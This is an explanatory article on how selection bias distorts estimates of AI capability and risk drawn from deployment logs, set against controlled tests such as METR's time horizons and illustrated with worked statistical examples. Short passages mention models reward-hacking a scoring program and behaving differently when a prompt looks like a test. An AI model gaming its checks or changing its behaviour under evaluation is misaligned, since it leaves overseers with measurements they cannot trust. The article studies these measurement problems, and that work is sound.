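# Selection bias when judging AI capability and risk from deployment logs

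## What deployment logs and controlled evaluations record

Companies that offer AI models to the public keep deployment logs, which record what users and the AI system did, including the prompts, the replies, the system's calls to outside tools, and the times. Researchers use these logs to study what a model can do, how reliably it does it, and how dangerous it is in use. The logs contain work that people actually wanted done, in quantities no test could match, but they are not a designed sample. Users decide which tasks to bring, how to word them, and when to give up. They often make these choices with the model's abilities in mind, and may never ask for something they expect it to do badly.

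Selection bias is the difference between a figure computed on the cases that entered the data and the same figure computed on all the cases the claim is about. For example, a bus company might estimate how long people wait by asking the passengers on board. Suppose 100 people come to a stop. Eighty board after waiting six minutes on average, and the other 20 give up after 20 minutes and walk. The survey gives an average of six minutes, but the average for all 100 people is 8.8, so the selection bias is minus 2.8 minutes. Surveying more passengers would not reduce it, because the people who walked are never on the bus.

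The main alternative to a log is a controlled evaluation, a test in which the evaluator, rather than the user, sets the tasks and conditions.

### What one row holds

Most company logs are private, but researchers have released two large public collections that show what data an analyst can use. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. The collection system stored each turn separately, with the user's request, all the earlier text of the conversation and the chatbot's response. The researchers had to join 2,713,695 turns into whole conversations by comparing the earlier text, the user's network address and browser details. Each row of the finished dataset contains a timestamped transcript, the user's country and state, a scrambled version of the network address and the browser's language settings.

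Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published another million conversations, with 25 models, in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. Each row has an identifier, the model's name, the text, the detected language and the output of a moderation tool that flags sexual, hateful or violent messages. Neither dataset has a column for whether the user got what they wanted, so analysts have to infer success rates from the text.

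Each row in a deployment log has come to cover more activity as AI systems have moved from chatting to acting. An AI agent works in sessions, and in each one it may make many tool calls (commands to open a file, search the web or run a program) without further input from the user. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its June 2026 Economic Index that the median conversation producing a blog post or article in its chat products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its programming agent, the median session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt. The choice of unit therefore changes the statistic. If an agent makes 200 tool calls in a session and one mistaken call ruins the result, its failure rate is 0.5% per call and 100% per session.

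How the two public collections recruited users shaped what the collections contain. WildChat's users could chat with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and without an account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, if they agreed to the release of their chats. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that this offer may have drawn people with low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. *Trust No Bot* (2024) likewise points to an incentive to bring sensitive or disallowed tasks.

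The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a free website that required no registration. Visitors could talk to Vicuna, an open chatbot, or compare two models side by side in the game-like Chatbot Arena, and the organisers published a leaderboard to keep visitors interested. People who come to compare models behave like testers, and *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that a larger share of prompts probed the models' capabilities and limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M than in Anthropic's own traffic.

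Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) give an idea of the size of such differences in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, which compares WildChat with about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among Copilot users active on ten days or fewer, 3.5% of conversations concerned creative writing and 5.1% programming, compared with 21.6% and 14.5% among WildChat users with the same level of activity. WildChat's mix of tasks was closest to that of Copilot's heaviest users, and its later months also contain large numbers of near-identical prompts that look scripted. Hicke and Tomlinson processed the two datasets differently, which may account for part of the gap but is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference in creative writing.

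### How companies analyse logs they may not read

Privacy limits what a company's staff can read in its chatbot logs, because users share personal and business secrets, and no human team could read millions of messages a day. Clio, the system that Tamkin and colleagues built at Anthropic, uses a model to read the conversations. Claude first summarizes each conversation by answering set questions, such as what the user wanted. Software then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts of similar meaning close together, and a standard algorithm uses the embeddings to sort the conversations into groups, thousands of them in a large run. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each group, writes a title and a description, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. Analysts normally see only the groups.

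Clio has several privacy safeguards. Claude is instructed to leave private details out of the summaries and group descriptions. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts; *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of privacy leaks from such systems, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of the cut-off. A model then reads the remaining descriptions and removes any that could identify someone. In a check on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw texts and 1.5% of the summaries contained private information, and the automated auditor found none in the group descriptions.

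A form of misuse that occurs in only three conversations falls below Clio's minimum group size, so it does not appear in the ordinary output. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding rare ones. Anthropic turns off the size thresholds for its own safety investigations.

Some labels are more trustworthy than others. Clio put 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics in the right category, and 84% of a similar set about harmful subjects. Reviewers who compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries judged 96% of the summaries accurate. These figures cover only what a conversation was about. Whether it went well is harder to establish, and for that companies use a model grader, an AI model that judges logged conversations. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude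 answer a set list of questions about each transcript, including whether the task succeeded. The answers also let them estimate how success falls as tasks get longer.

Hicke and Tomlinson checked a grader of this kind against two human annotators, who agreed with each other on whether a task was complete in only 62% of the sampled conversations. The grader, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, matched one annotator in 52% of conversations and the other in 39%. The sample overrepresented the rarer labels, and Hicke and Tomlinson estimate agreement of 72% and 81% on ordinary traffic. A stronger grader would presumably do better, but its labels are hard to check when people disagree about whether the user got what they wanted.

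### The filters between a task and a statistic

Potential tasks are all the tasks about which someone makes a claim, whether or not anyone gave them to the model. A claim that "the model can do most office work" covers an enormous number of them. Eight filters stand between a potential task and a published figure:

1. Someone has the task. In Anthropic's data, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.
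2. That person thinks of using AI. Managers made up 23% of the respondents to Anthropic's user survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.
3. They pick this product. Bing Copilot users sometimes asked for help in finding a website; WildChat users almost never did.
4. They phrase the request. Some WildChat users typed only "Hi", and the grader marked the task as incomplete.
5. The provider neither refuses the request nor bans the user. Anthropic removed a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write search-engine spam, which ended their contribution to the log.
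6. The user continues to the end. A programmer whose code still crashes after the third reply closes the window, and the record simply stops.
7. The conversation gets a grade. If a summary of a long conversation omits one of the user's requests, a grader working from the summary cannot judge it.
8. The conversation survives the analyst's exclusions. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results, and Anthropic's survey analysis dropped people with fewer than five sessions.

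A task enters the log only if someone has it, thinks of using AI for it, chooses that product and sends a request. The probability that all of this happens is the task's submission probability. The probability that the task is counted in the published figure is lower still, because each later filter multiplies it by another fraction.

Losing tasks does not by itself bias the statistic. If each of the eight filters passed 90% of tasks of every kind, 43% would remain (0.9^8), and the statistic would rest on fewer cases but stay unbiased. Bias arises when a filter passes some kinds of task at higher rates than others and the model's performance also varies by kind. Suppose users submit 90% of their ten-minute tasks and 30% of their ten-hour tasks. Relative to the ten-minute tasks, the ten-hour tasks then get a third of the weight they should, and if the model does worse on long tasks, the logs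 overstate its performance. The logs can also understate it, since people may do easy tasks themselves and give the model the ones they couldn't do.

### What a controlled evaluation fixes

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a widely shared measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure using about 170 tasks. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. One of the longest was an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies.

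Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is generally the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average in which one very slow attempt counts for less than in the ordinary mean. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and software scored the results. To get from those scores to a horizon, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for each model:

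p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls with task length, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. With natural logarithms and β equal to 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). A model with a horizon of 60 minutes would then succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, were close to that curve, with 50% success at 59 minutes and 80% at around 15 minutes.

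METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

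METR fixes the instructions, the tools, the time limit, and how much text the model may process in each run. It now runs each task six times, and reviewers look for reward hacks, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. No user decides in advance that a task is not worth trying, and if the model gives up halfway, the attempt counts as a failure.

Evaluators also select which tasks to use. METR's are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 features of messy real work, such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Models' success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each additional feature. Task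 lengths are also subject to selection, because they are based only on the times of people who succeeded. Of 558 timed human attempts on the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. If the people who would have needed longest tended to fail, the recorded lengths are too short. When METR (2026) announced an enlarged set of tasks in January, it stressed the need to define which distribution of tasks the measurement is about.

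The curve also relies on the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) relaxed this assumption when re-analyzing 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

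A fixed test can also run out of hard tasks, while a log keeps gaining them as long as users bring harder work. By May 2026 METR was warning that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When the best models fail few of the remaining tasks, the results also depend more on how analysts process them. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

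## Capability and the success rate on submitted tasks

A model's 70% success rate may describe the tasks users submitted, all potential tasks, or what the model could do with an expert user. These rates can differ by tens of percentage points for the same model. To distinguish them, let Y be 1 if the model succeeds at a task and 0 if it fails, and let S be 1 if a user submits the task and 0 if nobody does. For a task that nobody submits, Y is the result an ordinary user would have got by submitting it.

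- The true success rate, E[Y], is the average of Y over all potential tasks.
- The observed success rate, E[Y | S = 1], is the average of Y over submitted tasks. Assume for now that the log contains every submitted task, with the right grade.
- Capability is the highest success rate the model can reach over all potential tasks, given good prompts, suitable tools and a stated number of attempts.

The number of attempts can make a large difference. A model that solves a problem on 30% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts 83% of the time.

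Capability cannot be lower than the true success rate, because an expert could always type what the ordinary user types. The observed success rate can be higher or lower than either.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary prompting leaves capability unused. Appel and colleagues had Claude estimate the years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt and each reply. Across 117 countries, the average estimates for prompts and replies had a correlation of 0.925, and they concluded that Claude tends to give sophisticated answers only to sophisticated prompts. In a March report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference shrank to about 3 points when comparing users doing the same narrow type of task. Practice may explain the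 remaining difference, but so may selection, because the long-standing users are the ones who liked Claude enough to stay.

### The covariance identity

The gap between the observed and true success rates has an exact formula. The product YS equals 1 only when a user submits a task and the model succeeds at it, so the observed success rate is

E[Y | S = 1] = E[YS] / P(S = 1)

Subtracting E[Y] from both sides gives

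E[Y | S = 1] − E[Y] = (E[YS] − E[Y] × P(S = 1)) / P(S = 1) = Cov(Y, S) / P(S = 1)

The last step uses the definition of covariance, E[YS] − E[Y] × E[S], and the fact that E[S] = P(S = 1). The selection bias is the covariance between success and submission, divided by the share of potential tasks that users submit. It is positive if users are more likely to submit tasks at which the model would succeed, negative if they are more likely to submit tasks at which it would fail, and zero if submission and success are uncorrelated.

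Suppose there are 1,000 potential tasks, of which 400 are easy, 300 medium and 300 hard. A model succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks, 50% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones, so its success rate across all 1,000 tasks is 54%. Users submit all the easy tasks, 40% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones, and within each group their choice is unrelated to whether the model would succeed. The log then holds 400 + 120 + 15 = 535 tasks and, on average, 360 + 60 + 1.5 = 421.5 successes, so the observed success rate is 78.8%.

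The formula gives the same gap. E[YS] is 0.4215, and E[Y] × P(S = 1) is 0.54 × 0.535 = 0.2889, so the covariance is 0.1326. Dividing the covariance by 0.535 gives a selection bias of 24.8 percentage points. The model would have succeeded on about 25% of the 465 tasks that users did not submit.

### Why a larger log does not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote this identity to separate the quality of a dataset from its quantity. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Let f be the share of potential tasks in the log, ρ the correlation between success and submission, and σ the standard deviation of Y. The standard deviation of S is √(f(1 − f)), so

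selection bias = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The number of records enters the formula only through f. A million records are half of two million potential tasks but only a thousandth of a billion. The equation holds exactly for any dataset whose recorded values are accurate, however the records were selected.

Meng applied it to a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting that intention in the survey was about −0.005, which most researchers would treat as zero. Yet with that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, give an estimate no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400. The size of the equivalent random sample is approximately

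f / (1 − f) × 1/ρ²

The same arithmetic applies to a deployment log. Suppose the log contains one million of 100 million potential tasks, and the true success rate across all of them is 50%. An analyst who treated the log as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. If the correlation between a task's success and its entry into the log is 0.005, the estimate is off by 2.5 points, and the log is about as accurate as a random sample of 400 tasks. If the correlation is 0.05, the estimate is off by 25 points, and the log is about as accurate as a random sample of four. A correlation of 0.05 is about half the maximum possible in this example, because when only 1% of tasks enter the log and half would succeed, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.1 even if users submit only tasks that would succeed.

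Collecting more records by the same process narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the bias in the estimate. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Sampling randomly from the log doesn't correct the bias either. Appel and colleagues drew a million chat conversations at random from one week of traffic, which gives a precise estimate of that week's observed success rate but doesn't reduce the gap between that rate and the true one.

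An analyst cannot estimate the correlation from the log alone, because every task in it has S = 1. Meng could calculate the correlation for the election because the official count later provided the true vote share. Deployment logs have no such count, so finding the size of the bias requires outside information about the tasks that users did not submit.

### Which tasks users submit

A simple model of the user's decision helps to predict the direction of the bias. Let b be the user's believed chance that the model will succeed, V the benefit of a success compared with doing the work some other way, and c the cost of asking, which includes writing the prompt, waiting and checking the answer. The user submits the task if

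b × V > c

or, equivalently, if b is greater than c/V. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, consider a version in which people use a model for every question where their belief in its success passes a fixed threshold.

If effort and benefit are similar across tasks, users who know the model well avoid likely failures, so the success rate in the log is higher than it would be across all their tasks. Suppose someone has 100 tasks, each of which takes 15 minutes to set up and check and would save 30 minutes if the model succeeded. Submitting a task is worthwhile only if the model has more than a 50% chance of success. The model succeeds on 80% of tasks in a group of 60 and 30% of the other 40. A user who knows this submits only the 60, and the observed success rate is 80%, although the rate across all 100 tasks would be 60%.

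A newcomer who cannot tell the two groups apart might give every task a 60% chance. The expected saving is 18 minutes, which is more than the time it takes to try the model, so the newcomer submits all 100 tasks and the log shows the true rate of 60%. As users learn what the model is good at, the observed success rate can climb from 60% to 80% without any change in the model.

The log understates the model's success rate when users gain most from submitting the tasks it does worst. Suppose asking the model takes three minutes, and a user has 100 tasks. Sixty of them take two minutes each by hand. The model would succeed at 95% of these, but the user doesn't submit them because asking takes longer than doing the task. The other 40 would each take an hour by hand, and the model succeeds at 40% of them. The user submits all 40, because the expected saving of 24 minutes per task is well above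 the three minutes spent asking. The observed success rate is therefore 40%, while the true rate across all 100 tasks is 73%.

Appel and colleagues warn about the first effect, but some of their data fit the second better. In conversations about managing personal life, Claude judged that users could have done 96% of the tasks alone and that 78% of the tasks succeeded. In software development, the figures were 82% and 61%. People do bring the model work they cannot easily do themselves. But the data contain no unsubmitted tasks, so they cannot show whether the observed success rate is too high or too low overall.

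Nobody can try a model on every question, so users generalize from the answers they have seen. Vafa and colleagues studied how people do this. They asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses, using questions from 79 types of test task.

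For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the change was fairly predictable from the questions' text, and a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to cause it. Some of the resulting beliefs were mistaken. For example, people who saw Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic question wrong.

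### How a better model can have a lower observed success rate

Users change what they submit when a new model arrives. The table adds a better model to the earlier example of 1,000 tasks.

| | Potential tasks | Old model succeeds | Users submit | New model succeeds | Users submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 90% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Medium | 300 | 50% | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Hard | 300 | 10% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
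| All potential tasks | 1,000 | 54% | 53.5% | 72.5% | 85% |
| Observed success rate | | 78.8% | | 77.0% | |

The new model is better at every kind of task, and the true success rate rises by 18.5 percentage points. But the observed success rate falls by 1.8 points, because hard tasks grow from 3% of the log to 21%. If users had kept submitting the old mix of tasks, the observed rate would have risen to 89%. The selection bias, which is the gap between the observed and true rates, shrinks from 24.8 points to 4.5. An analyst who knew the difficulty of each task could undo the effect by reweighting the log. Even without that information, the number of successful tasks hints at the improvement, since it rises by 233.

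Users in this example can judge the model correctly and still try more hard tasks, because a 40% chance of success is worth taking when the benefit is large. Vafa and colleagues describe how overconfidence can cause the same reversal. In their example, one model can answer only arithmetic questions, while a second can answer arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user sees the second model handle advanced problems and concludes that it can do all mathematics. If there are ten questions of each type, the user gives the weaker model only the ten arithmetic questions, and it answers all of them correctly. The user gives the stronger model all 30 questions, and it answers 20 correctly. Vafa and colleagues prove that whenever one model correctly answers everything another does, and neither is always right or always wrong, some pattern of human choices will make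 the better model score worse in use.

The proof shows only that a reversal is possible. To look for one in practice, the researchers used their survey data to predict what people would believe about eight models, then scored how well those beliefs matched the models' real answers. With a confidence threshold of 50%, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, came first. With a threshold of 99%, which penalizes overconfidence heavily, it came last, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for the small model Alpaca. The difference is small and comes from predicted beliefs after a single answer, rather than from people who had used the models for weeks. All eight models are also long out of date. The experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for any claim about which current models people overestimate.

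Company data show the mix of tasks changing alongside the models. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had begun giving coding agents longer and higher-level tasks. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and success rates generally rose within these groups. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

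A shift from shorter to longer tasks could not have hidden an improvement of this size, because the success rate would have risen from 23% to 35% even if researchers had moved entirely from the shorter band to the longer one. Selection within each band is harder to rule out, because researchers decide which three-hour tasks to delegate. They may have become better at picking suitable ones, which would exaggerate the improvement. They may also have become more ambitious, which would hide some of it.

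The mix can also shift towards easier requests. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic saw personal use rise from 35% to 42% of conversations in its chat product, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. School holidays explain some of the fall in coursework, and a surge in sign-ups brought more casual users. Requests for help with personal life succeeded 78% of the time, compared with an average of 67%. If the extra personal conversations resemble those requests, this shift would raise the observed success rate even if the model stayed the same.

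### Confounding, grading error and behaviour under test

Selection bias is not the only reason a success rate from a log can mislead, and the remedies for the other problems are different.

A comparison is confounded when something that affects the outcome also affects which group a case belongs to. Anthropic's paying users chose Opus, then the company's most capable class of models, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but 45% of educational ones, and used it more for higher-paid work. Suppose Opus succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and the cheaper Sonnet on 75% and 50%. If 80% of Opus's tasks are hard but only 20% of Sonnet's are, Opus succeeds on 64% of its tasks overall and Sonnet on 70%. The better model looks worse even though the log contains every task submitted to either model.

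A similar problem affects the comparison between Anthropic's chat product and its API, for which Appel and colleagues found success rates of 67% and 49%. Chat users can correct the model over several turns, while each API record contains a single request and reply. But the two groups also bring different tasks, so the 18-point difference does not measure the effect of being able to correct the model alone.

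Grading error can distort a success rate even when the tasks are a random sample. Suppose a model grader recognises 95% of successes but also passes 30% of failures, perhaps because the wrong answers sound confident. If the true success rate is 54%, the measured rate will be 0.95 × 54% + 0.30 × 46% = 65.1%. The analyst has to check the grades against reliable ones, because adding the missing tasks would not fix this error. Appel and colleagues compared their chat graders with a human researcher's judgments on a small set of conversations and describe the graders as directionally accurate. They had permission to read only conversations in which users had given feedback, and these may not be typical.

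A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, for example by checking its work more carefully when a prompt looks like an exam. It might then succeed on 70% of a set of tasks in the evaluation and 60% of the same tasks in ordinary chats. Matching the mix of tasks would not remove this gap, because it comes from the change in the model's behaviour.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and had them all spend eight hours making the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment kept participants from saving the better model for harder work, so task difficulty does not confound the comparison.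 However, METR chose and tested only one task, and the speed-up on other research tasks could be larger or smaller.

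## Usage data compared with fixed-task tests

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how their models perform in real use, and readers who compared them with METR's time horizons found differences in opposite directions. In one comparison, Claude handles tasks almost ten times as long in real use as in METR's tests. In another, horizons based on METR's tests are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data.

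### One model with three time horizons

METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on software tasks that take people about two hours. Appel and colleagues looked for the task length with the same 50% success rate in a week of real use in November 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 handled most of the traffic. They sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and a million records from Anthropic's API, which businesses use to connect their own software to Claude.

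| | METR's tests | API records | Claude.ai chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tasks | METR | Mostly businesses | Mostly consumers |
| Human corrections | None | None within the record | Over several turns |
| Source of task lengths | Mostly timed people | Claude's estimates | Claude's estimates |
| Who judges success | Scoring software | Claude | Claude |
| 50% success at | About 2 hours | 3.5 hours | About 19 hours, extrapolated |

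Claude graded each transcript for success and estimated how long a competent professional would have needed to do the work without AI. The researchers then matched the transcripts to tasks in O*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations and their tasks. One task, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6% of the chats. The researchers averaged the success grades and time estimates for each task and fitted a straight line to the averages.

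In the API data, success fell from around 60% for occupational tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for those of more than five hours, and the trend line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In the chats, success fell so slowly that the researchers had to extrapolate the trend line to reach 50%.

Extending a line this far magnifies any error in its slope. Suppose the chat line were straight in hours and fell from 67% at 3.1 hours, the averages for all chats, to 50% at 19 hours. It would drop 1.07 percentage points an hour. The line would instead reach 50% at 14 hours if the true drop were 1.5 points an hour, and at 26 hours if it were 0.75 points.

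Averaging by occupational task can also flatten the line, because a task such as debugging can range from fixing one small error to reworking a whole program. Suppose Claude succeeds on 70% of half-hour debugging jobs and 30% of 4.5-hour ones. For report-writing jobs of the same lengths, the rates are 90% and 50%. Three quarters of the debugging jobs are short, and three quarters of the reports are long. Debugging then averages 60% success at 1.5 hours, and report-writing averages 60% at 3.5 hours. A line through the two averages is flat and never reaches 50%, even though success is 40 percentage points lower on the long jobs than on the short ones in both kinds of work.

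The API horizon also seems to depend on how much weight each occupational task gets. Across all API records, the success rate was 49% and the average task length was 1.7 hours. A line fitted by least squares, the usual method, passes through the average of its data, so if every record had counted equally, a falling line would have dropped below 50% by 1.7 hours. The line instead crossed 50% at 3.5 hours, which suggests that uncommon occupational tasks got more weight than their share of the traffic, and that Claude did better on them.

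Lenient grading could also lengthen the measured horizon. The grader in the earlier example, which passes 95% of successes and 30% of failures, would report a 50% success rate on tasks where the true rate was only 31%. In METR's formula with β equal to 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 31% success rate on 4.5-hour tasks. This grader would therefore turn a two-hour horizon into a 4.5-hour one, even on a random sample of tasks.

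On tasks of under an hour, Claude does worse in the API data, with a success rate of about 60% compared with at least 67% from the same formula. Neither a lenient grader nor users who avoid likely failures would produce this shortfall, but vague requests might, and so might jobs that Claude could not finish in a single reply.

### User selection or corrected steps

Appel and colleagues offer two explanations for the long horizons. One is that users choose their tasks, which Anthropic (2026), in a shorter account of the findings, calls a form of selection bias. The other is that chat users can break a long job into steps and correct each one before moving on.

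A short calculation shows how strong the selection would have to be. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and selection changes them as follows:

observed odds = true odds × (chance of submitting a task that would succeed / chance of submitting one that would fail)

With a two-hour horizon and β equal to 1, the true odds of success on a task of t hours are 2/t. Where the log shows 50% success, the observed odds are 1, so the ratio in brackets must be t/2. The API log reaches that point at 3.5 hours, which gives a ratio of 1.75. Businesses would therefore have to be 1.75 times as likely to submit a 3.5-hour task if Claude would complete it as they would be if Claude would fail. That is easy to believe of companies that try out a process before automating it.

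The ratio for the chats is 9.5. Selection alone is unlikely to explain the 19 hours, because consumers would need to be very good at telling which 19-hour tasks Claude could manage, and Vafa and colleagues found that people often misjudge a model from the answers they have seen. The calculation assumes that METR's curve for software also fits the work in the chats, which includes a lot of coursework and writing.

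User corrections can greatly increase how often Claude completes a job. If a job has ten steps, Claude gets each one right 80% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, Claude completes the job 11% of the time (0.8^10). If a user spots each failed step and has Claude retry it once, the success rate rises to 96% per step and 66% for the whole job. The 19-hour figure would then measure what Claude and an attentive user can do together, whereas METR's two-hour figure measures what Claude can do alone.

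The shorter horizon in the single-reply API data fits this explanation, but API and chat users bring different tasks. Programming and mathematics made up 52% of API use and 36% of chats, while educational tasks made up 4% of API use and 16% of chats. Some API records also come from the middle of a longer session, so the request may already include the results of earlier corrections.

Researchers could separate the explanations with two experiments. To measure how much corrections help, they could take a random sample of long chats, give Claude only the opening request and the attached files, and see how far the success rate falls. To measure selection, they could have users attempt long tasks with Claude that the users had decided not to bring to it, making corrections as usual. Counting the corrections in existing chats would not show how much they help. Users make more corrections when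 a task is hard, so heavily corrected chats could have a low success rate even if every correction helped.

Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. Allowing for failed tasks reduced the estimate to 1.2 points with the chat success rates and 1.0 with the API rates. Both sets of rates come from tasks that users submitted, so both lower estimates are still too high if Claude would do worse on tasks they didn't submit.

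### Turn lengths and the deployment overhang

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses Claude Code logs to measure how long each turn lasts, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell to about 42.

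Anthropic compared these times with METR's far longer estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives that estimate as 4 hours and 50 minutes. Anthropic concluded that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It acknowledged that the two measures are not directly comparable, but wrote that together they suggest users give models less latitude than they could handle.

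The difference in units could account for the whole gap. METR measures how long a person would need for the task, while Anthropic measures how long Claude ran. METR's figure is 6.9 times Anthropic's. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, which would fit the speeds METR reports for agents, a 42-minute turn covers about five hours of human work, roughly equal to the METR horizon.

A sensible user also wouldn't give Claude every task up to the 50% horizon. With β equal to 1, the success rate is 80% at a quarter of the horizon, which for Opus 4.5 is about 73 minutes of human work. At seven times human speed, Claude would finish that in about ten minutes. By this 80% standard, users gave Claude more latitude in the longest turns in the log than its reliability justified.

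The 45-second median is also weak evidence of an overhang. Someone who asks for one line of code gets a short turn however capable the model is. Many longer jobs stop because the model lacks information. When Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%. When users interrupted it, they did so to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. METR's tests provide most of this information at the start, so a model that could work for an hour in a test may have to stop after five minutes in actual use.

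Anthropic's main argument for the overhang is that the longest turns grew smoothly, without a jump at each model release. If autonomy depended only on capability, Anthropic reasons, each new model would have caused a jump. The smooth rise suggests that other things were changing, such as users' trust, their ambitions and the product itself. But a product that improves every day can produce smooth growth even if users already give each version all the autonomy it can handle.

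Changes in the user population further complicate the trend. Anthropic says that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Suppose established users take 100,000 turns a week, and 200 of those last longer than 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is then above 45 minutes. If newcomers add another 100,000 turns, all of them shorter, only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than 45 minutes, so the percentile falls to 45 minutes even though no established user has changed their behaviour. The doubling came too late to explain the rise in autumn, but it may explain the decline after mid-January. Anthropic also suggests that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

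Usage data from Anthropic's own staff provide some evidence about results as well as time. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 during that period, so the better model may explain the gains. The staff also chose the tasks, and Claude judged how hard each task was and whether it succeeded.

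Differences between users at the same time are more persuasive evidence of an overhang. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. If both groups have access to the same models, the newer users may be giving Claude less autonomy than it could handle. They may also have good reasons for caution, such as being less able to notice when something has gone wrong. Experienced users interrupted 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they were still monitoring Claude. To show an overhang directly, researchers would have to give Claude the same tasks with more and with fewer required approvals, and check that the results were equally good.

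### Sampling by tool call

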